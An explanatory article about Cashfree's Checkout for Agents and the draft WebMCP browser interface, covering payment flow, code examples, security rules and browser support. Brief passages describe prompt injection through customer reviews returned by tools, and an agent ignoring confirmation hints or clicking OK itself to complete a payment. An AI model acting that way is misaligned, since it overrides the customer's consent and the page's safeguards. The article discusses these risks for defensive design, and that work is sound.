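# Cashfree's Checkout for Agents and WebMCP

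## What Cashfree launched

On 6 November 2026, the Indian payments company Cashfree launched Checkout for Agents, a feature for AI agents on the online payment page it runs for merchants. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to take actions for a person, such as shopping on a website. The feature lets them work through the payment page by calling a set of defined actions, instead of reading and clicking through a page designed for people. The customer still approves the final payment. According to Business Standard's *Cashfree makes its checkout readable for AI agents to speed up payments* (2026), Cashfree is rolling the feature out to all its merchants, who don't need to do any integration or engineering work.

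### An ordinary online order

Cashfree was founded in 2015 and is based in Bengaluru. In an October press release, Cashfree (2025) said that it processes $80 billion of transactions a year for more than 800,000 businesses, and that its backers include State Bank of India and the start-up investor Y Combinator. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, has authorised Cashfree as a payment aggregator, a regulated company that collects customers' payments for merchants and passes the money on to them.

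Suppose a customer wants to buy a ₹1,500 pair of shoes from a small online shop. The shop's website holds the product pages and the cart. When the customer clicks the pay button, the shop's server sends Cashfree the amount and order number, and the website sends the customer's browser to a hosted checkout, which is a payment page run by Cashfree. The page shows the amount and the available payment methods. Cashfree says it supports more than 100.

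If the customer picks UPI (Unified Payments Interface, India's system for instant payments between bank accounts), a UPI app on the customer's phone shows the payee and the amount and asks for a PIN. The customer's bank checks the PIN and moves the money. If the customer picks a card, the details go into a form on the page, and the bank that issued the card then asks for further proof of identity, commonly a one-time code sent by text message.

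Cashfree normally learns within seconds whether the payment went through and tells the shop, which can then pack the shoes. The money first goes into an escrow account, a bank account that keeps merchants' money separate from Cashfree's own. Cashfree later takes any fee and pays the rest into the shop's bank account. The shop never has to handle a card number or make its own arrangements with each bank and card network. The RBI regulates this work through its Master Direction on Regulation of Payment Aggregator, which also covers payments for foreign trade. Cashfree (2025) announced in December that J.P. Morgan Payments had become a bank through which Cashfree processes import payments under these rules.

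Cashfree owns the hosted page, so any change it makes there reaches every shop that sends customers to the page, without the merchants having to do any work. Cashfree's product page lists WebMCP, the technology behind the new feature, as live on "Hosted Checkout" and switched on by default. This is a little narrower than "all merchants", because a shop that has built its own payment form on top of Cashfree's systems does not send its customers to the hosted page. Such a shop presumably gains nothing until somebody adds similar actions to its form.

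### The same order with an agent

Now suppose the customer asks an AI agent to buy the shoes. Several kinds of agent could try. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* lists browsers with a built-in agent, such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and personal agents that run on the customer's own device, such as the open-source OpenClaw. Business Standard names Instinct and Grok Bot as personal agents that are quickly gaining users in India, for tasks from ordering groceries to booking travel.

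An agent that reaches an ordinary payment page has to find the order amount, find and click the UPI option, check what changed on the page, and continue like this until the payment request appears. This is called browser automation, because the agent reads, clicks and types on a page made for people. PYMNTS's *Google Introduces WebMCP to Give Browser Access for AI Agents* explains that this method may fail when a company rearranges its checkout, or even when a developer renames a label in the page's code that customers never see.

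It also costs money at every step. AI companies bill for a model's work in tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. Each time the agent looks at the page, the model takes in the page's contents as tokens and generates more tokens to decide what to do next. An agent that gets lost halfway and starts again uses tokens on both attempts.

WebMCP is a draft browser interface proposed by engineers at Google and Microsoft. It lets a web page give an agent a list of named actions, such as starting the checkout. The agent calls an action through the browser, and the page's code carries it out.

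### Cashfree's reasons

Cashfree set out to stop agents from getting stuck at the last step of a purchase. Hindustan Times' *As AI agents go shopping, Cashfree wants to link intent and payments* (2026) describes agents that often struggle to select a payment option or fill in fields on websites designed for people. Cashfree told Business Standard that with defined actions, an agent should reach the payment in fewer steps, stall less and enter less information in the wrong fields, while using over 40 per cent fewer model tokens.

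Some personal agents are free or have a free tier, and others already charge, often in proportion to the tokens they use. Cashfree expects more of them to move to paid plans, at which point the extra tokens used in a long, clumsy checkout would add to the customer's bill.

Cashfree promises merchants fewer abandoned orders. That is plausible, since an agent that cannot find the UPI button will not complete the purchase, but the launch report gives no completion rates before or after the change. When an agent uses the WebMCP actions, the browser marks them as coming from an agent, so merchants can also tell these payments apart from those that customers make unaided. On safety, Cashfree argues that agents get a defined route through the checkout of a regulated payment aggregator.

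Reeju Datta, a co-founder of Cashfree, told Business Standard that the company had spoken to more than 50 founders who are building AI agents. Datta concluded that WebMCP was "the clearest way to solve this for every merchant on Cashfree at once". People who build agents are likely to know where agents fail, but they also benefit if somebody else fixes the problem. In these remarks, Datta did not name the founders or say how many had asked for WebMCP in particular. Reaching every merchant at once is probably the stronger reason for choosing it. Few small shops would write and maintain their own set of actions for agents, and an agent's developer could hardly make separate arrangements with 800,000 businesses.

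There is some evidence of demand. When Cashfree launched a prepaid wallet for agents later in November, it said that traffic from AI agents on its checkout had grown 16-fold since the financial year began in April. Business Standard's *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (2026) reports the figure without a starting number, so agents could still account for a very small share of visits. The figure also measures traffic, not completed payments. Most of the period came before Checkout for Agents existed, so the growth helps explain why Cashfree built the feature but is little evidence of how well it works.

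### Earlier agent products

Cashfree spent about a year launching other ways to connect payments to AI before it launched Checkout for Agents. These launches built on a server for MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects AI models to tools running on a server and gives WebMCP its name. Kawale's *Cashfree Payments rolls out AI-first module across core products* describes a beta version of this server that let a merchant's AI model do routine jobs such as creating payment links and verifying customers' identities.

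Cashfree launched Agentic Payments next, on 9 October 2025, at the Global Fintech Fest. It was for merchants with their own shopping agent. The customer chats with the merchant's agent about what to buy, and when the customer is ready to pay, Cashfree's software takes over the conversation and collects the money there, without sending the customer to a checkout page. It relied on newer payment methods, including UPI Reserve Pay, which lets a customer set money aside in advance, and fingerprint or face checks for cards. Cashfree argued that moving customers between screens drives them away. It cited unnamed industry reports that friction at checkout stops 60 to 70 per cent of online purchases in India. That figure is hard to assess without knowing how the reports distinguished friction from customers simply changing their minds.

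On 17 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, Cashfree (2026) announced Cashfree Here, which it developed with Mastercard and the food delivery company Swiggy. A business that has built an app inside ChatGPT or Claude can use it to accept UPI and card payments without the customer leaving the chat. Cashfree says that customers previously had to switch to another tab to pay and then come back. Customers enter their card details in a sealed-off frame within the chat, and Cashfree says that these details never reach the AI model.

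In August 2026, Cashfree launched Relay, an agent for the merchant's back office. Business Standard's *Cashfree rolls out AI agents for merchants to automate payment operations* (2026) reports that Relay retries failed payments, contacts customers who abandoned a cart, confirms cash-on-delivery orders before dispatch and files disputes. Cashfree is targeting ₹20,000 crore (₹200 billion) of lost orders, and claims that Relay can cut a small business's weekly work on payments from around 60 hours to 45 minutes. Relay is free for now, but Cashfree plans to charge later based on results, such as the number of carts it turns into orders. Business Standard notes that processing payments earns thin margins and that services like Relay give payment companies another source of income, which partly explains the pace of the launches.

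Agentic Payments and Cashfree Here both require the merchant to build something, either a shopping agent or an app inside an assistant, and the customer to choose to shop there. Checkout for Agents requires neither, because the customer's own agent arrives at the same payment page as everyone else, even if the merchant never planned for it.

### Whether Cashfree was first in India

Cashfree may well be the first Indian payments company to put WebMCP on its checkout, but no independent source confirms it. Business Standard's report of the launch does not call it a first. Cashfree's product page uses the phrase "India's first" for Cashfree Here and for payments inside a chat, not for WebMCP.

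The products of Cashfree's main rivals are consistent with the claim. Razorpay is the most likely to cause confusion, because in April 2025 it announced that it was the first Indian payment gateway to launch an MCP server. Despite the similar name, MCP differs from WebMCP in that a merchant's AI assistant connects directly to Razorpay's systems to create a payment link or start a refund, without using a payment page. Inc42's *Smart Pay*, an article on agents in Indian payments, reports that Razorpay, Cashfree and PayU had all adopted MCP by the time it was published. Razorpay has also run a trial with OpenAI and the National Payments Corporation of India, which operates UPI. PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India* reports that customers in the trial authorise an agent in advance to spend up to a limit. Radar Digital's *Razorpay integrates payments into Meta's AI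 on WhatsApp* reports that in November 2026 Razorpay added payments to the agent that Meta offers to businesses on WhatsApp.

PayU's closest product is Agent HQ, a store of ready-made agents for small merchants. In a press release published by Business Standard, *Meet PayU Agent HQ* (2026), PayU promises to make merchants' goods available to buy through ChatGPT, Claude and WhatsApp. In its developer documentation, PayU contrasts today's payment on a checkout page with future payment inside the conversation, so it has worked on replacing the page that Cashfree is adapting.

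Paytm sells an "Agentic AI Card Checkout", which carries purchase details forward so that the customer reaches card authentication sooner. Paytm also gives developers access to its payment systems through MCP. Juspay has a command-line tool that helps programmers and their coding agents install its checkout on a website, but the tool doesn't help shopping agents make purchases there.

None of these is a WebMCP checkout. But the lack of an announcement is weak evidence, because WebMCP actions are only code on a web page, which a company could add without telling anyone. Cashfree could also at most be the first in India. PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026) came out seven weeks before Cashfree's launch, and Stripe and Shopify had WebMCP in their checkouts before the end of September (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026, *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents*; Southern, 2026, *Shopify Extends WebMCP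 Into Checkout For Browser Agents*).

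## How WebMCP lets a web page offer actions to an agent

A web page offers actions through WebMCP by registering them with the browser as tools, usually in JavaScript. The agent that calls these tools can be part of the browser, a browser extension, or a program inside the page, such as a shop's chat assistant.

*WebMCP* is a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, part of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards. The draft is not a W3C standard, and its May 2026 text still has blank sections. Chrome has a working version, so Google's guides for web developers describe some behaviour that the May text doesn't cover.

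### A tool that reads an order's total

Suppose the online shoe shop wants agents to be able to find out how much a customer owes. Its developer could add this code to the order page:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'get_order_total',
  description: 'Returns the total for the order on this page, in rupees.',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      include_delivery: {
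        type: 'boolean',
        description: 'Whether to add the delivery charge.'
      }
    },
    required: ['include_delivery']
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute: async ({ include_delivery }, { signal }) => {
    const response = await fetch('/orders/current', { signal });
    const order = await response.json();
    const total = include_delivery
      ? order.goods + order.delivery
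      : order.goods;
    return `Total: ₹${total}`;
  }
});
```

The browser runs this code when the page loads. It checks, among other things, that the page has permission to register tools and that no other tool on the page has the same name. It then adds the tool to the page's list of tools. If a check fails, the page's code gets an error and the agent never sees the tool. The code now begins with `document.modelContext`, as in MCP Playground's *WebMCP in 2026*, though older guides use `navigator.modelContext`.

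The agent calls the tool by its name, `get_order_total`. A name can have up to 128 characters, all of which must be unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens or full stops. The developer can also add a title for the browser to show to the user.

The description explains in ordinary language what the tool does. The model uses it to decide whether the tool suits the task, so vague wording can lead to the wrong choice. For example, if the shop also had a tool that returned the total of all past orders, the words "on this page" would help the model distinguish the two. The security guidance on Google's documentation site, Chrome for Developers (2026), recommends keeping a description under 500 characters and a name under 30, because agents may have their own limits.

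The input schema lists the inputs that the tool accepts, written in JSON Schema, a common machine-readable format for describing data. Here the only input is `include_delivery`, which is required and must be true or false. A schema can also limit an input to a fixed set of choices. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), Chrome's guide to writing tools in JavaScript, gives the example of an order search in which the agent must pick one of five periods, from today to the last six months.

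Neither the May draft nor Chrome's guide describes the browser checking the agent's inputs against the schema, so a careful developer would check them in the page's code. If a model sent the word "no" instead of the value false, the code above would add the delivery charge, because JavaScript treats any non-empty text as true.

The execute function carries out the action, and it can often reuse code that the page already has. *WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025), which first set out the interface, describes a stamp collection page with a form for adding stamps. The form and the agent's tool both call the same `addStamp` function, so the new stamp appears on the screen whichever one the user chooses.

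Under `annotations`, the developer can add hints about how the agent should treat the tool. All of them are false by default. When true, `readOnlyHint` means that the tool looks something up and changes nothing. It suits `get_order_total`, and an agent may take it as a reason to call the tool without first asking the customer.

`untrustedContentHint` means the tool's output may include material the developer can't vouch for, such as customer reviews. Someone could put instructions to the agent in a review, an attack known as prompt injection. The hint lets the agent's software handle the text more carefully, for instance by marking where it starts and ends.

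Chrome also has a hint, `consequentialHint`, for actions with serious or irreversible results. Klepper and Beaufort give booking a flight, transferring money and deleting data as examples, and explain that agents and browsers can use the hint to require the user's confirmation. A fourth hint, `debugging`, marks tools meant for developers so that a shopping agent can leave them out. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that the group decided in August to add it, and Chrome supports it from version 156.

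The page's developer supplies each hint, and the draft does not require the browser to check that a "read-only" tool really leaves everything unchanged. A developer who mistakenly gave a payment tool that label could cause an agent to skip a confirmation. The agent's maker decides how much weight to give the hints. Chrome for Developers (2026) offers a demonstration extension that always treats them as accurate, to show developers how hints can alter an agent's behaviour.

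### Calling the tool

Suppose the customer opens the order page and asks the browser's built-in agent what the shoes will cost with delivery. The browser gives the agent a snapshot of the page, which the draft calls an observation. The snapshot lists the page's tools and often includes a screenshot, so the agent can see roughly what the customer sees.

The draft lets each browser decide when to take a snapshot and how to present the tools to the model. A browser could use MCP for this, or the model provider's own format for "function calling", the usual term for a model requesting an action from other software. In either case, the Web Machine Learning Community Group expects the browser to include security details such as which site each tool came from.

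An agent written in the page's own JavaScript instead calls `getTools()`, which returns the available tools in alphabetical order. If the page adds or removes a tool, the browser sends the page a `toolchange` event, and the agent can call `getTools()` again.

The model reads the tool list together with the customer's question. The question is about the order on the page, so `get_order_total` is the obvious choice, and the words "with delivery" mean that `include_delivery` should be true. At this point the model has only produced a request, which might look like this:

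```json
{
  "name": "get_order_total",
  "input": { "include_delivery": true }
}
```

*When to use WebMCP and MCP* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2026) explains that the model usually chooses the tool, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs it. The harness can also call a tool without input from the model, for example while recovering from an error.

The browser passes the request to the page, where it joins the queue of other JavaScript work and waits if the page is busy. The execute function then runs with the inputs the model chose.

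In the example, the function requests the current order from the shop's server. The request comes from the shop's own page in the customer's browser, so the browser attaches the customer's login cookie, as it would if the customer had opened the order page themselves. The server uses the cookie to identify the customer and return the right order, so the agent doesn't need a password and the shop doesn't need a separate login for agents. But a tool can therefore do whatever the page can do on the customer's behalf, including spending money if the shop has saved a card and allows purchases without further checks.

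If the shoes cost ₹1,500 and delivery costs ₹80, the function returns the text `Total: ₹1580`. The browser hands this to the agent, and the model uses it to answer the customer. An agent inside the page could find the tool and make the same call in a few lines:

```js
const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
const tool = tools.find(t => t.name === 'get_order_total');
const reply = await document.modelContext.executeTool(
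  tool, { include_delivery: true }
);
// reply is now "Total: ₹1580"
```

The reply can be much longer than this, but the model has to read all of it. Chrome's security guidance recommends at most 1,500 characters per result. Returning only the total is therefore better than returning the whole order and having the model find the total in it.

If the customer stops the agent before the reply arrives, the browser sends the execute function a cancel signal, which is the `signal` in the code above. The function passes it to `fetch`, which abandons the request to the server. This is enough for a tool that reads a total, but cancelling is less reliable for a tool that places an order, because the server may already have acted on the request.

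A page can also withdraw a tool when the action no longer makes sense. The shoe shop might remove its tool for changing the delivery address once it has dispatched the order. As of Chrome 153, withdrawing a tool no longer interrupts calls already running.

### Turning a form into a tool

Many actions on a website already have a form, with fields to fill in and a button to press. WebMCP lets a developer turn such a form into a tool by adding a few labels to its HTML, the language that sets out a page's contents. The draft calls this the declarative form of WebMCP, and calls registration through JavaScript the imperative form. A form for discount codes could look like this:

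```html
<form toolname="apply_discount"
      tooldescription="Applies a discount code to this order.">
  <label for="code">Discount code</label>
  <input type="text" id="code" name="code" required>
  <button type="submit">Apply</button>
</form>
```

The browser works out the input schema from the form's fields. In this case it would list one required text input, `code`, and take its description from the label that customers see. The developer can write a different description for the agent with `toolparamdescription`. If the form has a drop-down menu, its options become the list of permitted values.

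*Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes what happens in Chrome when an agent calls such a tool. The browser brings the form into focus, fills in the fields and draws a dashed outline around the form. By default, it then waits for the user to click Submit, so the user can read and correct what the agent entered before anything goes to the website.

A developer can remove this pause by adding `toolautosubmit`, which makes the browser submit the form as soon as it has filled in the fields. Google Chrome Labs' *A web platform proposal* uses this setting on a form that reserves a 30-minute consultation. The setting would be a poor choice for a payment form, unless the customer has to approve the payment somewhere else.

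Submitting a form normally opens a new page, which is awkward for an agent waiting for a reply. The page's JavaScript can instead keep the current page open and send the agent a result using the `respondWith` method. The browser also marks the submission as coming from an agent, so the website can treat it differently, for example by returning a short error message that a model can act on. The group has also proposed taking the reply from structured data on the page that opens after submission.

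For a shop with simple forms, marking them up takes much less work than writing tools in JavaScript. But in the May 2026 draft of the specification, the section on marked-up forms contains only a "TODO" and a pointer to a separate explanatory document, and the steps for turning a form into a schema are missing. Developers can follow Chrome's guide in the meantime, but a second browser maker would have no complete rules to follow, so the same form could produce a slightly different schema in each browser.

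### Asking for the user's input

A tool should usually ask the user before buying something, though it can read a total without interrupting them. In the original proposal, Walderman and colleagues included a method for this called `requestUserInteraction`. In their example, when an agent calls a tool named `buyProduct`, the page shows a confirmation box, and the code continues only if the user clicks OK. If the user clicks Cancel, the agent gets an error message that the user cancelled the purchase.

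The Web Machine Learning Community Group has never specified how the browser should carry out requestUserInteraction. The April and May 2026 texts of its *WebMCP* listed the method but had only a "TODO" in place of its steps. On 9 June, *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput* (bwalderman, 2026) proposed a new method to replace it. The GitHub account bwalderman belongs to Brandon Walderman, the Microsoft engineer who co-wrote the original WebMCP proposal.

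The new method, `requestUserInput`, would have three modes. In "interactive" mode, the page shows its own dialog, much as in the `buyProduct` example. In "form" mode, the agent receives a schema describing the information the page needs, and the agent's software collects the answers from the user. In "url" mode, the user goes to a separate web address for a sensitive step such as signing in or paying.

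The form and url modes would also work when the agent's browser runs on a remote server and the user can't see the page. W3C (2026) minutes from 11 June describe the proposal as a response to the need to involve the user outside an ordinary browser.

Dominic Farolino, an editor of the draft, preferred to begin with interactive mode alone. Farolino also objected to adding the method before anyone had written its steps. He agreed to remove the old one until the group settled on a replacement.

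Google's guides are inconsistent about whether WebMCP has a method for asking the user. In September, Chrome's security guidance still described `requestUserInteraction` as part of the draft. Klepper and Beaufort's JavaScript guide, updated in mid-October, includes no such method, and its execute function receives only the agent's inputs and the cancel signal.

There is no settled way yet to ask the user for confirmation, but developers have some workable substitutes. The execute function is ordinary JavaScript, so it can show a dialog and wait for a click before it returns a result. Developers can also set the hint for consequential actions and rely on the agent or browser to ask, or use a marked-up form and leave the final click to the user.

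None of these guarantees that a person made the decision. The agent might ignore the hint, and if it can also click on the page, it could presumably press OK or Submit itself. Payment approval is safer somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the UPI app on the customer's phone.

### Restrictions on pages and sites

WebMCP works only on secure pages, which for a public website means pages loaded over an encrypted HTTPS connection. Without encryption, someone controlling the network between the shop and the customer could change the page in transit and insert their own tool.

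Most of the other restrictions depend on a page's origin, the combination of its protocol, host name and port. `https://shop.example` and `https://pay.example` are different origins, and browsers normally prevent a page on one from reading data on the other. An old browser feature, `document.domain`, weakens this separation by letting pages at `orders.shop.example` and `help.shop.example` both set their domain to `shop.example`, after which each can access the other's contents.

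In August, Chrome for Developers (2026) explained that WebMCP was available only on pages with origin isolation, where `document.domain` has no effect. This requirement was meant to keep a page's origin stable for as long as its tools existed, because a tool belonging to one site could otherwise come within reach of another. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the HTML Standard, defines the `Origin-Agent-Cluster` header, which websites can use to request this isolation. Chrome disabled WebMCP for websites that used the header to opt out.

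Searchfox's *WebMCP*, a test for browser makers, checks the origin isolation rule. On a page with `document.domain` enabled, a marked-up form must not become a tool, and `getTools()` must fail with a security error. By 7 October, Google had removed the passage on origin isolation from its overview without saying there whether the rule had changed. It is safer for developers to assume that the rule still applies, and few modern websites should have trouble meeting it.

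A page embedded in another site needs permission before it can register tools. Suppose the shoe shop shows a payment form from `pay.example` in an iframe, a frame that displays one web page inside another. By default, the browser refuses to register any tools from that frame. The shop has to add `allow="tools"` to the code that embeds it:

```html
<iframe src="https://pay.example/checkout" allow="tools"></iframe>
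```

This rule stops an advertisement or video player from adding tools to a shop's page without the shop's permission. It also means that the work of adding WebMCP depends on how a merchant takes payments. A hosted checkout that opens as its own page can register tools immediately, but one that appears inside the merchant's page can do so only after the merchant changes a line of code.

Once the shop has given permission, the browser's own agent can see the payment form's tools. The shop's chat assistant still can't, because it runs on the shop's page and its origin differs from the form's. For the assistant to use a payment tool, `pay.example` must name the shop's origin in the `exposedTo` setting when it registers the tool, and the assistant must name `pay.example` when it calls `getTools()`. Both origins must be secure.

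Chrome's security guidance advises developers to share tools only with sites they trust. Even a read-only tool, such as one called `getFavoriteProducts`, can reveal a customer's tastes to any site that can call it. The guidance recommends sharing such a tool only with sites to which the developer would be willing to send the same data directly.

The `exposedTo` setting does not hide a tool from the browser's own agent. In the May draft, the agent's snapshot includes the tools of every frame on the page, whatever origins their developers have listed. A single agent may therefore see tools from the shop, the payment company and anyone else with permission. The browser needs to pass on each tool's origin so that the model can tell whether a tool called `pay_now` came from the payment company or from another frame.

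### WebMCP and MCP

WebMCP borrows MCP's idea of a tool with a name, a description and an input schema. The draft even compares a page that uses WebMCP to an MCP server whose tools run in the page. Klepper and Kulikowski stress that WebMCP is neither an extension of MCP nor a replacement for it. They compare MCP to a company's call centre, which customers can reach from anywhere, and WebMCP to an expert in the shop, who can help only while the customer is there. The main differences in their comparison are these:

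| | MCP | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | On a server | In the web page |
| Whose login it uses | Its own credentials | The user's current session |
| When tools are available | Whenever the server is running | While the page is open |
| How an agent finds tools | The user or an app adds the server | The page registers them |
| What the user sees | Nothing, or a display in the agent's app | The website itself |

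When a merchant's AI model creates a payment link through Cashfree's MCP server, it works on the merchant's account, and no customer needs to be present. A WebMCP tool on a checkout page would instead act within one customer's visit, on the order the customer is looking at.

The difference in login also affects how much a business has to build. To let customers check their orders through MCP, the shoe shop would have to run a server that can identify which customer each agent represents. With WebMCP, the tool uses the session the customer started by signing in to the website. However, WebMCP doesn't work when the customer is away from the site, so an agent couldn't use it to check a delivery overnight without opening a browser. A shop might reasonably use MCP for order tracking and WebMCP for the cart.

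WebMCP supports only tools, while an MCP server can also offer ready-made prompts and resources, such as files for the model to read.

WebMCP puts the browser between the page and the agent. Walderman and colleagues considered this better than having the two exchange MCP messages directly, partly because the browser can adapt if MCP changes, so the page's code can stay the same. The browser can also enforce the web's security rules, such as the restrictions on embedded pages.

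A WebMCP tool exists only while its page is open, because its execute function sits in the page's memory and works with the page's data. If the customer closes the tab or moves to another page during a call, the group intends the browser to tell the agent that the call failed. The agent should not assume that nothing happened, since the shop's server may already have received the request.

This also makes tools hard to find in advance. An agent has to open a page to learn whether the page has any tools, so it can't search the web for shops that support WebMCP. Walderman and colleagues suggested that websites might one day list their tools in a separate file, which an agent could read without loading the page. They decided against relying on such a file alone, partly because a fixed list can't change with the state of the page. For example, a shop may want to offer a payment tool only when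 there is something in the cart.

An online purchase often involves several pages, and the available tools change between them. When the customer moves from the shoe shop's cart to a payment company's hosted checkout, the shop's tools disappear. The agent then has to get a new list of tools from the browser, and it can continue with defined actions only if the checkout page has registered its own tools.

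## Which browsers and assistants support WebMCP

Cashfree's tools help a customer only if the customer's agent runs in a browser that supports WebMCP and calls the tools. Otherwise, the agent has to read and click through the payment page as before. The ChatGPT desktop app is the clearest example so far of an assistant that can call WebMCP tools. Chrome has offered WebMCP as a trial, and Apple opposes it.

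### From a proposal to a public trial

WebMCP is a proposal, not a web standard, and engineers at Google and Microsoft put it forward in 2025. Business Standard's report on Cashfree's launch named the right companies but wrongly called WebMCP a standard and said it was proposed "earlier this year". W3C minutes from 18 September 2025 show the Web Machine Learning Community Group already comparing initial proposals from the two companies. Ten people had voted to make WebMCP part of the group's official work and nobody had objected, so the change took effect on 25 September.

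At that meeting, the group decided to focus on people working alongside an agent and leave unattended automation for later. It couldn't agree on whether a page's JavaScript should access WebMCP through `window`, `navigator` or `document`, three objects that browsers already provide to every page. Walderman passed on a concern from inside Microsoft that developers associate `navigator` with the whole browser, not with one page.

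The first public version used `navigator` anyway. It came out in February 2026 in Canary, Chrome's early test version, according to MCP Playground. *Ready for Developer Testing*, a notice from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, lists it for Chrome 146. Developers had to turn on a setting to try it. This preview may be why some press accounts date WebMCP to 2026.

By May, attaching the tool list to `navigator` was causing a technical problem, explained in *How should `Document`-scoped objects interact with `window.navigator`?* (2026) from the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews the design of new web features. Each tool list belongs to one loaded page, but a browser can keep the same `navigator` object when it replaces a blank starting page with the real one. It would then have to swap the tool list inside an object that was supposed to stay the same. Attaching the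 list to `document` avoids this, and Chrome made the change in July.

The origin trial began with Chrome 149. An origin trial lets websites use an unfinished feature with real visitors for a limited time (Google, 2026). The website's owner registers its domain and adds a code to its pages, and visitors don't have to change any settings. Cashfree could therefore register its payment domain once for all the merchants on its hosted checkout.

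WebMCP is still only a proposal, and Google describes it as "a proposed web standard". It is a Draft Community Group Report, so it isn't yet on the path to becoming a W3C standard (Nabors, 2026, *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*). It would first need to move to a W3C working group for formal review. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of the TAG's review of WebMCP, mentions a proposal in June to add it to the Web Machine Learning Working Group's tentative plans. In September, TAG members also discussed an effort to set up a new working group on communication between web pages and browsers with agents.

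### Support in each browser and assistant

Support breaks down as follows, going by the latest dated evidence for each product up to early December 2026:

| Browser or assistant | WebMCP support |
|---|---|
| Chrome on computers | Origin trial, planned for versions 149 to 156 |
| Chrome on Android | Origin trial, planned for the same versions |
| Gemini in Chrome | Promised in May 2026, release unconfirmed |
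| Edge | Origin trial, with a listed end date of 17 November 2026 |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Announced on 26 August 2026 for its built-in browser |
| Firefox | None; Mozilla is discussing changes with Google |
| Safari | None; Apple opposes the draft |

Chromium estimated in its May plan for the trial, before Apple had objected, that Chrome 157 would be the first version to offer WebMCP to every website. That estimate is not evidence that Google has released the feature. On 26 October, the TAG still listed concerns it wanted the developers to address before release. If Google ended the trial without a release or an extension, Cashfree's tools would stop working in Chrome, but customers could still pay on the page and agents could still click through it.

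Support in Edge is less certain. Nabors reported in September that Microsoft had put WebMCP behind a flag, a setting few users would find, and questioned how committed the company was to a draft it had helped write. Microsoft also offered an origin trial, which let registered websites use WebMCP without the flag, but its listed end date was 11 days after Cashfree's launch. Unless Microsoft extended the trial or released the feature, most Edge users can no longer benefit from Cashfree's tools. The trial's terms also allow Microsoft to stop it at any time without notice, which is awkward for a company building a payment product on it.

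A browser can also support WebMCP without its own assistant using the tools. Google (2026) said at its developer conference in May that Gemini in Chrome, the browser's built-in assistant, would "soon support" WebMCP. In August, Google's Farolino told the TAG that Google and Microsoft had both found WebMCP much better for users than having Gemini or Copilot operate a page directly. PayPal wrote in September that both companies were enabling support in their browsers. None of these statements confirms that either assistant now calls WebMCP tools for ordinary users.

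OpenAI announced on 26 August that the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser supports WebMCP. Before then, no major assistant was known to use it. According to *ChatGPT Now Supports WebMCP* (nekuda, 2026), ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex can find a website's tools when they visit it, and the customer doesn't have to install anything for each shop. nekuda sells WebMCP services, so it has an interest in the technology's success, but PayPal also reported the launch.

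Nabors reports that OpenAI retired Atlas, the separate browser in Mastercard's list of shopping agents, and moved its browsing features into the ChatGPT app. On the day of the WebMCP announcement, OpenAI also brought its ChatGPT browser extension to Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. But nekuda describes WebMCP support only for the desktop app's browser and ChatGPT Sites, so customers who use the extension may not get it.

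Chrome users can also install one of several independent browser extensions that let an AI model find and call a page's tools. They are useful for developers and enthusiasts, but most shoppers are unlikely to install one just to make a purchase.

Mozilla has become more favourable to WebMCP. In June, one of its reviewers proposed a neutral position until there was evidence of how websites used WebMCP. By August, Farolino had told the TAG that Mozilla supported the JavaScript version in particular. On 9 October, Farolino said that Google was working closely with Mozilla on the changes needed to win its support, and asked the TAG to wait for Mozilla's updated position. This account of the talks comes from Google. Even if Mozilla's position is favourable, Firefox won't support WebMCP until someone implements it.

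### Why Apple opposes WebMCP

Apple's WebKit team, which develops Safari's browser engine, formally opposed WebMCP on 11 June 2026. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*, a page that tracks browser support, lists eight areas of concern, including privacy, security, internationalisation and the choice of venue for the work. According to the page, WebMCP in its current form is very unlikely to reach Baseline, a label for features that work in all major browsers.

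Apple's main argument is that websites should fix the page itself. For example, an agent might be unable to choose a shoe size because the shop's size buttons have no proper labels. A blind customer using a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, would probably get stuck at the same point. Labeling the buttons properly would let both continue, while adding a `select_size` tool would help only the agent.

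Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes the WebKit engineer Mike Wyrzykowski as saying, "An agent acting on a user's behalf is, in effect, assistive technology". Wyrzykowski therefore thinks an agent should operate a website as its user would, without special treatment. He wants improvements to go into HTML and ARIA, a set of labels that tell screen readers what each part of a page does.

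WebKit also doubts that tools will be as reliable as their supporters expect. In a passage quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team notes that an agent still has to choose a tool from its name and description, which can be ambiguous, and can't verify that the tool matches its description.

Farolino replied that better labels would not be enough. He pointed out that Apple's Siri operates Mac apps only through App Intents, a system in which each app defines actions for Siri to call. Apple chose this over having Siri work the buttons, even though Mac apps are known for being accessible. The comparison is imperfect because people choose which apps to install, while an agent may open a website its user has never seen. Still, it suggests that good labels and defined actions can serve different purposes.

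Yoav Weiss of Shopify, whose stores already offer WebMCP tools, argued that HTML could not cover everything that shops need. Shopify's tools include searching a catalogue and looking up store policies, and other kinds of website need different actions. For HTML to cover all of these, the web's standards groups would have to agree on labels for them in advance. Idan Levin, whose company sells WebMCP services, added that labels help an agent understand a button, but the agent still has to click, wait and read the page again.

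Farolino argued that most of the security risk would exist without WebMCP, because agents already browse the web and can enter personal information on the wrong site. Matthew Atkinson, a TAG member, partly agreed but thought that building WebMCP into browsers before anyone had solved these problems would make things worse.

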